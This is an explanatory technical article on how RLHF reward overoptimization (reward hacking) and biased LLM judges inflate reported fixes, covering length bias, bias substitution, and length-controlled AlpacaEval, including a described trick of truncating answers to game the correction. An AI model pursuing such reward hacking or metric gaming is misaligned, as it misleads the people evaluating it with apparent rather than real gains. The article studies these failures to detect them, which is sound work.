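# How evaluation flaws inflate reported fixes for reward overoptimization in RLHF

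## What a fix for reward overoptimization claims and how the claim is scored

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness, tone or the quality of a summary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of current post-training, alongside instruction tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

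People cannot rate every answer that RLHF training produces, so developers fit a second network, the reward model, to a sample of human judgments and train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates human judgment, so a language model trained hard enough against it produces answers that score higher but are no better, or are worse. Researchers call this reward model overoptimization, or reward hacking, and have published dozens of methods to reduce it.

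Showing that a fix for reward overoptimization works requires a measure of answer quality other than the proxy reward model. This is usually another language model, another reward model or a group of human raters, and each can make the same mistakes as the proxy. A reported gain may then come from longer or more confident answers instead of better ones.

### From comparisons to an optimized policy

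*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) set out the usual RLHF sequence for summarizing Reddit posts. It started with a language model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Labelers saw a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The reward model learned to predict those picks. It was a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra output layer that returns a single number. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the policy to raise that number. The policy is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

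The reward model minimizes a loss that comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the labeler chose, $y_l$ the one the labeler rejected, $r_\theta$ the score from the reward model with parameters $\theta$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The difference between two answers' scores is therefore the predicted log-odds that a labeler picks the first over the second, so a lead of 1 means a predicted 73% chance. Because only differences matter, adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predictions.

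The policy $\pi$ then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave the main reason for the penalty: it keeps the policy in the range of answers where the reward model is valid. The best policy under this objective has a closed form, which Lambert derives. It multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. At $\beta = 0.5$, one extra point of reward makes an answer about 7.4 times likelier relative to its rivals, whether the answer earned the point by being right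 or by being long.

Best-of-$n$ sampling skips the training. It draws $n$ answers from the original model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This also shifts the distribution of answers, by a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for $n = 16$ and 5.9 for $n = 1000$.

### The overoptimization curve

As optimization proceeds, the proxy score keeps rising, while true quality rises at first, then flattens and falls. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model under a range of KL penalties, then asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization helped. With more optimization, human preference dropped below what the reward model predicted, and with the most optimization, the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with labelers' preferences.

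Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted formulas to the curve, with a large "gold" reward model in the place of the human labelers. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score then follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \ \text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d) \ \text{ for reinforcement learning,}$$

where $a$ reflects the early gain and $b$ how quickly it decays. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at its starting level at $d = a/b$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, to take easy numbers, the peak comes at a divergence of 4, which best-of-$n$ reaches at about 148 samples. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of $b$, so their curves turned down later.

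Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to extrapolation. For example, if the longer answer was always the better one in the training comparisons, the reward model learns that length is good, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. The researchers had seen policies do this in other experiments.

A fix should make the best available policy better than the best one available without it. Many comparisons support only a weaker claim. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty did not raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence and worked like stopping the run early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. A method like this will beat an overtrained baseline by a wide margin but only tie with the same baseline stopped at the right time.

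### The main families of fix

Ensembles combine the scores of several reward models, in the hope that an answer one model overrates will not be overrated by the rest. *UMM-RM* (2025) also describes a variant that needs less compute because it averages the models' parameters into a single model. Length penalties subtract a fixed amount of reward for each token, or word fragment, in the answer. Debiased reward models are trained to ignore an unwanted feature. In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one to track length and the other to ignore it, and discarded the length output before reinforcement learning. Regularization constrains the policy instead of correcting the reward. Its standard form is the KL penalty, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a penalty on gradients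 works better, most clearly when the reward model is weak.

### Four instruments of proof

The easiest way to test a repaired reward model is to measure its accuracy on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and answers with known preferences. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks as people did, so the test requires no policy. A single accuracy number can hide opposite changes on different kinds of pairs, as Chen and colleagues' results show. People had preferred the longer answer in 66% of their test pairs, so a rule that always picks the longer answer would score 66%. The ordinary reward model scored 70.1% and the debiased one 69.2%, but accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on the pairs where people chose the longer answer and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on the pairs where they chose the shorter.

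Audit accuracy also predicts the behavior of a trained policy only loosely. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models of graded quality. Accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used audit set, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-$n$ selection and 0.61 with the outcome of reinforcement learning. Even so, 13 of the 30 published works on bias mitigation that the paper surveys never isolated the effect of the fix on the quality of a policy's answers.

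A gold reward model replaces human judgment throughout, both labeling the proxy's training data and scoring the policy. This makes it practical to draw the whole curve instead of one or two points.

The most common measure in development work is the win rate under an LLM judge. A strong language model reads a prompt and two answers, one from the policy with the fix and one from a comparison policy, and picks the better answer. The win rate is the share of prompts on which it picks the policy with the fix. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the "most important, most reliable" check on whether reinforcement learning improved a model. It advises using at least 500 prompts and swapping the order of the answers, and it treats a win rate above 55% as a meaningful improvement and above 65% as a strong one. Papers do not all report the same quantity. Chen and colleagues use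 a "win score", calculated by subtracting losses from wins, dividing by the number of prompts, multiplying by 100 and adding 50. With 150 wins, 90 losses and 60 ties, the win score is 70, while a win rate that counts each tie as half a win is 60%.

Human preference evaluation works the same way, with people as judges. It costs more, so authors use less of it, and the *Guide* reserves it for choosing the final model. Chen and colleagues had eight college students rate answers to 60 prompts in each comparison.

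Evaluators can agree that a fix helps but disagree on how much. Lamparth and colleagues relay results for a 2023 fix by Shen and colleagues, which trains a small extra model to absorb length bias and then discards it. Against the policy trained without the fix, the policy trained with it won 57.5% of comparisons with human raters as judges, 59.6% with GPT-4 and 61.4% with AlpacaFarm's judge. Without error margins, these differences could be noise, or they could arise because the evaluators gave different weight to features other than quality.

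### A model of the evaluator

Let $A$ be an answer from the fixed policy and $B$ an answer from the comparison policy. Suppose the evaluator's log-odds of preferring $A$ are

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ preferred})}{P(B \text{ preferred})} = w_q\,\Delta q + \sum_k w_k\,\Delta f_k$$

where $\Delta q$ is the difference in true quality, $\Delta f_k$ the difference in a surface feature $k$ such as length, formatting or confident tone, and each $w$ the weight that the evaluator gives to it. True quality already includes whatever good a feature does. If an answer is longer because it covers something the reader needed, the benefit sits in $\Delta q$. A faultless evaluator would thus have $w_k = 0$ for every surface feature, and any other value is an error. Real evaluators are less tidy than this, since a judge may reward length up to a point and then punish it, but a weighted sum is enough to show where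 false gains come from.

A feature confounds the evaluation only if the fix changes it and the evaluator weights it wrongly. For example, a judge that strongly favors longer answers doesn't bias a comparison between answers of equal length.

The proxy has weights of its own. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's reliance on surface features as the coefficients $g_k$ of the best linear fit of its score to those features over an audit set. Put this into the closed form for the optimized policy. Under light optimization, and if feature $k$ is uncorrelated with everything else in the reward, training raises the average of that feature by about $g_k \mathrm{Var}(f_k)/\beta$. The evaluator then credits the policy with about

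$$\frac{w_k\, g_k\, \mathrm{Var}(f_k)}{\beta}$$

in log-odds, with no change in quality. The credit is positive whenever proxy and evaluator err in the same direction, which is what shared bias means here. Chen and colleagues name the same danger in words: LLM evaluators have biases that the reward model has too, and the policy can learn to exploit them.

The *Guide* offers a rule of thumb that a rising reward with a flat win rate signals reward hacking. The rule is sound, but a rising win rate doesn't rule out reward hacking, because the judge can share the reward model's biases. Suppose a judge adds 0.4 to the log-odds of a win for every 100 extra tokens. Then 50 extra tokens add 0.2, which raises the win rate from 50% to about 55%, the *Guide*'s threshold for a meaningful improvement, even if the answers are no better. Testing on more prompts narrows the confidence interval but doesn't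 reduce the bias. The *Guide* also advises watching for large shifts in answer length.

### Three explanations of a gain

Suppose an evaluator puts a weight of 1 on quality, 0.4 on each 100 tokens of length and 0.7 on each point of confident tone on some rating scale. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to other weights.

| What the fix did | Quality | Length (tokens) | Confident tone | Log-odds | Win rate |
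|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers | +0.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.4 | 59.9% |
| Same exploitation, credited by the evaluator | 0 | +100 | 0 | +0.4 | 59.9% |
| Exploitation moved to another feature | −0.1 | −50 | +1 | +0.4 | 59.9% |
| Better and shorter answers | +0.3 | −100 | 0 | −0.1 | 47.5% |

A win rate of 59.9% is consistent with a real improvement, no improvement or a slight decline in quality. Researchers can count tokens and rate tone, but they can't tell from the win rate alone how heavily the evaluator weighs these features or how much the responses differ in quality.

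Reported gains are often only partly real. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, human preference for their summaries over the reference summaries fell by about 5 points, to about 65%, so most of the advantage remained.

Ensembles are also worth checking for exploitation that the evaluator rewards, because reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to learn the same errors. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Eisenstein and colleagues in which a PaLM-2 judge rated answers selected by an ensemble above those selected by a single reward model. Hacks common to all members of the ensemble, such as overlong summaries, persisted. Better answers may explain the whole gain, but the study did not compare the surface features of the two sets of answers, so features that the judge overrates may also have contributed.

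When a fix shifts exploitation to a different feature, the problem is harder to spot because the fix visibly works on the feature it targets. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. In their experiment, a length penalty shortened the answers while the policy became more confident and less accurate.

The table's last row shows an evaluation error hiding a real improvement. A fix that makes answers both better and shorter loses to the unfixed policy under a judge that overrates length, and researchers may well drop it. Stiennon and colleagues measured a similar bias in their own reward model. They had labelers make small edits that improved summaries, then checked how often the model scored the edited version higher. Over all edits, the model did so 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. When the edits also made the summary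 shorter, the figures were 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people. In log-odds, the model fell short of people by about 0.66 on these shortening edits, compared with 0.1 over all edits. If an evaluator had the same 0.66 shortfall when comparing whole policies, it would prefer a fix that shortened answers only about 44% of the time when people preferred it 60% of the time.

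## How answer length raises an LLM judge's win rate

People choose the longer of two answers slightly more often than the shorter one. A reward model trained on those choices learns a much stronger preference for length, and training against it makes the policy's answers longer. If the LLM judge also favors length, it can prefer these answers even when they are no better, which inflates the win rate.

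### How a small imbalance becomes a strong preference

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked answer length throughout RLHF on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, labeled by humans. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, labeled by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of assistant replies. A language model deliberately wrote one reply in each pair to be better than the other, so the pairs needed no labeling afterward. For each set, the researchers trained a reward model based on Llama-7B, then a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. An LLM judge built on early-2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 compared each policy with its starting model on 500 prompts.

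| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
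| Win rate, longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The correlations in the second row are measured across eight answers to the same prompt. WebGPT has the weakest length imbalance in its data but the strongest correlation in its reward model, so how often the longer answer wins is a poor guide to what the reward model will learn. Singhal and colleagues found a likely reason by tracking the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair. For most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, so the model barely distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one. The pairs it separated confidently were mostly ones where people had chosen the longer answer, and its confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where they had chosen the shorter one. The reward model seems to rely on length when other differences between answers are too hard to learn. Balancing the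 data by length did not remove the correlation on RLCD.

Newer preference data can show only small length differences, but a policy under optimization pressure can exploit even a small preference for longer answers if it is consistent. In the comparisons that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training set, reports that a reward model's preferred answers were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, with a length-reward correlation of 0.31. The reward model picked the longest of five candidates for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. *PIKA* concludes that length is not the dominant factor, which fits these figures.

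Some reward models favor shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often five reward models ranked a correct solution to a grade-school math problem above an incorrect one. Four did better when the correct solution was concise, and one of these was right 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. The fifth, based on DeBERTa, an older and smaller architecture, was right 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model for harmlessness, a task where refusals are short and rarely harmful. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO did not make answers longer.

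Replacing the learned reward model with a rubric doesn't necessarily stop answers from getting longer. Mahmoud and colleagues, as cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that criteria rewarding the presence of something carry 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics they studied. Longer answers satisfy more of these criteria, so the policy still lengthens its answers.

### Reward gains at equal length

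To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the policy with its starting model inside each band:

$$\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{start}}\right)$$

Here $\bar r_b$ is the mean reward of the answers in band $b$, $n_b$ is the number of answers from both models in that band, and $N$ is the total number of answers. If a policy earned all its extra reward by moving answers from short bands to long ones, the non-length gain would be zero.

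On WebGPT, longer answers accounted for nearly all of the reward gain. The mean reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. The gain at similar length was 0.25 out of 0.94 on RLCD and 0.48 out of 0.89 on Stack. Stack's starting model already wrote answers close to the length limit, so training had less room to raise the reward by lengthening them.

The WebGPT figure is based on little data, because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few length bands contained answers from both models. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with the KL penalty tripled, which kept WebGPT answers to 120 tokens on average. The within-band share rose to 15.1% on WebGPT, stayed near half on Stack at 56.5%, and fell to 19.1% on RLCD. Length still accounted for most of the reward gain on WebGPT and RLCD. These figures concern the proxy reward, however, and readers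 may have valued some of the added length.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then removed the learned reward model and paid the policy for length only:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. An answer of exactly $L$ tokens scores 1 and an answer half as long scores 0.5, regardless of content. Training still used the KL penalty.

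On WebGPT, the policy rewarded only for token count won 56% of comparisons against the starting model, and ordinary PPO won 58%, so the length reward alone reproduced six of the eight points that ordinary PPO gained over an even split. On Stack and RLCD, its win rate was one point higher than ordinary PPO's. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 2 points, so the results on these datasets are no evidence that a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons improved the policy more than the length reward did.

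The same experiment contains evidence that the judge did not simply favor longer answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the length-only policy won 56% with 118 tokens. On RLCD, training on length without the KL penalty produced 163-token answers and a win rate of 51%, against 64% for 98-token answers with the penalty. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive padding, so the policy reaches the target by writing more descriptive text. Some of the length-only gain may therefore come from real improvement, or from a feature other than length that the judge overrates.

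The result is still a problem for anyone who uses a win rate to defend a reward model. On WebGPT, a reward that ignores content gets a 56% win rate, so the reward model's 58% is weak evidence that it captured human preferences.

### Judges' and people's taste for length

A judge's preference for longer answers is a bias only if the longer answers are no better. For the first test in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) generated 100 answers to each of three creative writing prompts and had GPT-4 compare pairs of them in both orders. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. But the longer answers may have been better, so this result alone doesn't establish a bias.

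They then used human choices as the reference. The data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of paired conversations in which people marked the more helpful one. Saito and colleagues measured bias as a difference between two error rates:

$$P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{person chose shorter}) - P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{person chose longer})$$

GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. Both models agreed with people much more often when people had chosen the longer conversation.

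These values overstate the difference between judges and people, because people in this dataset also favored longer answers, and a second group with the same tastes would score above zero. Suppose people choose the longer answer 60% of the time regardless of content. A second person with the same habit would disagree with 60% of the choices for the shorter answer and 40% of those for the longer one, and would score 0.2. Saito and colleagues point out that the metric also ignores the size of the length difference.

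When people prefer longer answers, it is hard to tell whether they are biased toward length or recognizing better content. In 99.3% of the original human comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the one designed to be better. The same annotators then judged pairs again after the outputs were rewritten to reverse the length difference, but the rewriting may have changed the content too, so the researchers still could not separate length bias from substance.

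### Judges of 2025 and 2026

The GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 results describe older judges, and measurements on newer ones conflict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 2,391 answer pairs from MT-Bench, a standard question set with expert votes. The correlation between the length difference and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. A correlation over that many pairs has a sampling error of about 0.02, so none of these values differs clearly from zero. Norman and colleagues recommend that people who validate judges stop emphasizing length bias for standard pairwise prompts.

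They also warn against generalizing, since they used a single prompt and turned off reasoning in the models that have it. Another weakness is that a raw correlation doesn't hold quality fixed. If the longer answers in MT-Bench are slightly worse on average, a judge that rewards both length and quality could show no correlation.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) came closer to holding quality fixed. It expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length and treated a tie as the correct verdict. Each judge's score was the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. All five had looked equally neutral in Norman and colleagues' study. When Soumik cut answers short instead, all five preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so they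 could recognize when extra length carried content.

With only 50 pairs, Soumik's scores have a standard error of up to 0.14, so those for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are compatible with no bias. One of the paper's summary claims, that every model scored negative, also contradicts its own figures. But his test resembles the comparison that matters when evaluating a fix, in which two policies answer the same prompt and one has learned to write longer answers.

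Three other studies bear on padding only indirectly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical answers to the same question under the same judge, controlling for the model that wrote each answer and the answer's position. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, or 3.00 places better in six-turn conversations. Longer medical answers may also cover more, so this is an upper bound on the bias. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) subtracted human scores from LLM scores on questions about code. The difference had a correlation of 0.18 with answer length, which explains about 3% of its variation. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those from smaller models trained for the task but did not score higher.

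A judge can also be biased toward longer answers without changing a leaderboard. *AudioJudge* (2025) looked at pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties, and every judge model preferred the longer one. The ranking of systems still matched the human ranking with a correlation above 0.9, partly because the bias favored no particular system. In a comparison between a fixed and an unfixed policy, the bias can consistently favor one policy, because the fix may change length in the same direction on nearly every prompt.

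### Which fixes gain and which lose

Suppose one standard deviation of extra length adds 0.8 to the log-odds that a judge prefers an answer. If a policy's answers are half a standard deviation longer than its opponent's but no better, its log-odds of winning rise by $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, which gives a win rate of 59.9% if the length difference is the same on every prompt. If the two policies' lengths instead vary independently across prompts, each with a standard deviation of one, the average win rate is about 58%.

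A weight of this size is plausible for some of the judges Soumik tested. With ties counted as half a win, Llama 3.3 preferred the expanded version 72% of the time, which is 0.94 in log-odds, or 0.64 for each doubling of length. If each doubling has the same effect, a policy whose answers are 50% longer would win 59% of comparisons without being any better. With GPT-4o as the judge, the same calculation gives a win rate just under 50%.

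A judge that prefers longer answers overstates the benefit of a fix that lengthens them and understates the benefit of one that shortens them. Suppose two fixes improve quality by the same amount, worth 0.25 in log-odds, so that a judge indifferent to length would give each a win rate of 56.2% over the unfixed policy. The fix that lengthens answers by half a standard deviation wins 65.7% of the time, while the one that shortens them by half a standard deviation wins 46.3% and so appears to do harm. When the two fixed policies are compared directly, the one with longer answers wins 69% of the time, although they are equally good.

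A low win rate for shorter answers doesn't prove that their length caused it. On RLCD, Singhal and colleagues added a length penalty that cut answers from 94 tokens to 72, and the resulting policy won 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. A stronger KL penalty reached the same proxy reward and won 43%, even though it left answers at 97 tokens. Both policies may have lost because the penalties limited optimization that would have raised their win rates.

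Fixes that don't target answer length can still change it a great deal. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes BSPO, which lowers the estimated value of tokens that are very improbable under the reward model's training data. The paper compares BSPO with ordinary PPO and several other fixes, tracking answer length during training with a maximum of 512 tokens. Ordinary PPO approached the maximum, as did an ensemble that averaged the scores of four reward models and subtracted a penalty for their disagreement. PPO with a KL penalty and an ensemble that used the lowest of the four scores wrote shorter answers. BSPO has no length control, but its answers settled at a length that Dai and colleagues call a balance between concise and detailed.

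The disagreement penalty probably failed to limit answer length because the four reward models, which differed only in their random seeds, all favored long answers.

A judge that favors length would therefore raise the disagreement-based ensemble's win rate against the lowest-score ensemble, even though both combine the same reward models. It would also lower BSPO's win rate against ordinary PPO, which makes a BSPO win there more credible. But if BSPO's answers are longer than the lowest-score ensemble's, a BSPO win over that ensemble could partly reflect the judge's preference for length.

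In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues used GPT-4o in place of human raters. By the end of training, ordinary PPO won only 46.8% of comparisons with its starting model, while BSPO won 61.5%. GPT-4o was close to neutral on length in Soumik's test. If PPO lengthened its answers in this run too, a judge that favors longer answers, as Llama 3.3 did, could have pushed PPO's win rate above 50% and made it look like an improvement.

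## Correcting win rates for length and what the correction misses

If a judge favors long answers, researchers can try to subtract the effect of length from the win rate. The length-controlled win rate does this with a regression on the judge's verdicts. In its developers' tests, it removed much, but not all, of the benefit of asking a model for longer answers. Its assumptions can also fail when a fix changes length, content and style together.

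### The three terms of the regression

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions that resemble what users typed into an early chatbot demo. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each of the tested model's answers with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and returns the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. The benchmark's designers randomized the order of the answers but did not adjust for length, because people in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. Developers then began competing on a public leaderboard, where longer answers could raise a model's score.

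Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They modeled the judge's verdict on instruction $x$ as

$$P(m \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big((\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_{m,b}\tanh(d_x) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

where $m$ is the tested model, $b$ the baseline and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The normalized length difference $d_x$ is the length of the tested model's answer minus that of the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation of this difference across instructions. The three terms inside the parentheses stand for the model, the length and the instruction, in that order.

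The model term is the tested model's advantage in log-odds, and it is the same on every instruction. The length term passes $d_x$ through tanh, which levels off at 1 and −1. A normalized difference of 1 becomes 0.76 and 2 becomes 0.96, so length differences beyond that add almost nothing to the term. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ sets how strongly the verdict depends on length. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ measures how difficult instruction $x$ is for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ measures how much the tested model's advantage varies with that difficulty. For example, the baseline might be much stronger on coding than on other tasks.

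When the two answers are equally long, the length term is zero. The length-controlled win rate drops that term and averages what remains:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}(m,b) = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\right]$$

The result still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns 45% into 55%.

Correcting for length can change which model wins. Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.2, the length coefficient is 0.9, and the tested model's answer is longer by a normalized difference of 1. The length term is then 0.9 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.69, which brings the total to 0.49 and the raw win rate to about 62%. Removing the length term leaves −0.2, a corrected win rate of 45%.

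### Why the length coefficient needs a penalty

Dubois and colleagues estimated the instruction difficulties once, using all the models on the leaderboard. They fitted the other coefficients separately for each model so that adding a new model would not change existing scores. They also lightly penalized large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, because a developer could otherwise exploit the correction by cutting answers short.

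Suppose a developer cuts 90% of a model's answers to a few characters and leaves the best 10% at the baseline's length. The model wins 1% of comparisons with the cut answers and 60% with the rest, for a raw win rate of 6.9%. Because the short answers almost always lose and the normal-length ones usually win, a regression without the penalty attributes the losses to length. Leaving the instruction term aside, it predicts a win rate of 60% at equal length.

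When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it. The 25.9% is higher than the corrected 19.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo's ordinary answers, so outputs with almost no content can score highly under a length correction. The penalty makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first and only the remainder to length. They found that it barely affected models whose outputs had not been manipulated to game the metric.

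### What the 2024 tests found

The main test asked models to "answer with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. For five of the six models, the table gives the raw win rate under each prompt, in percent, followed by the corrected one:

| Model | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Verbose prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
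| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

The correction worked well for GPT-4 Turbo, narrowing the range of its scores from 41 points to 10, and for Mixtral, whose corrected scores barely varied. It did less for the other models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's range grew slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2 points, although win rates near zero have little room to vary. In log-odds, which avoid that problem, the range shrank by 78% for GPT-4 Turbo, 42% for Claude 2.1 and about a third for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

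Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a model told to be concise can leave out something useful. But asking Claude 2.1 for detail still raised its corrected win rate by 5 points without any training. If a fix for overoptimization produces a similar gain, that gain could come from the same kind of change in how the policy answers.

The correction also reordered the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places, and Claude 3 Opus rose five. Three open models in the raw top 15, whose answers averaged between 2,195 and 2,616 characters, fell eight places each. The names of all three include PairRM, a reward model that developers use to rank answers for preference training. One of them, a Mistral model from Snorkel, had a higher raw win rate than Claude 3 Opus (34.9% to 29.0%) but a lower corrected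 one (30.0% to 40.4%). Dubois and colleagues found the largest losses among open models that had gone through RLHF, and said this fits the hypothesis that those models had exploited AlpacaEval's length bias.

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" compares its corrected win rates with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Arena ratings from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena voters may like long answers too, so removing the effect of length could have lowered the correlation. The increase suggests that GPT-4 Turbo, the judge behind the win rates, favored length more than the voters did. The evidence is not conclusive, because the bootstrap p-value for the difference was 0.07.

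A high correlation across a leaderboard is also weak evidence that a metric can accurately compare a policy with a fix to the same policy without it. The 38 models differ widely in ability, and a metric can put them in nearly the right order while being several points off for two similar policies.

### The benchmark and its judge in 2026

Researchers still use the corrected win rate, as Lamparth and colleagues did in May 2026 to re-evaluate published fixes for length bias. However, the judge behind the 2024 scores, gpt-4-1106-preview, may no longer be available. A user's post in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that OpenAI shut the model off on March 26, 2026, although the company's later list gave the date as October 23. OpenAI may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, according to its *Deprecations* policy.

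Without that judge, nobody can score a new policy on the same scale as the 2024 leaderboard. Researchers who substitute another judge have to refit the regression, because its coefficients describe one judge's verdicts. Soumik tested five judges and found that their preferences for expanded answers ranged from strong to slightly negative, so the size of the correction could change considerably. The 2024 tests don't establish how well the method works with a newer judge.

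The baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, is also outdated. It was released in November 2023, and by late 2024 a tuned model with 8 billion parameters had a win rate above 50% against it.

### Plotting score against length

A simpler approach is to compare policies whose answers have the same average length. Chen and colleagues did this to test *ODIN*, their reward model with separate outputs for length and quality. Its training loss is

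$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}\big(r^Q + r^L\big) + \lambda_L\Big(\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)\Big) + \lambda_O\,\big|W_Q W_L^{\top}\big|$$

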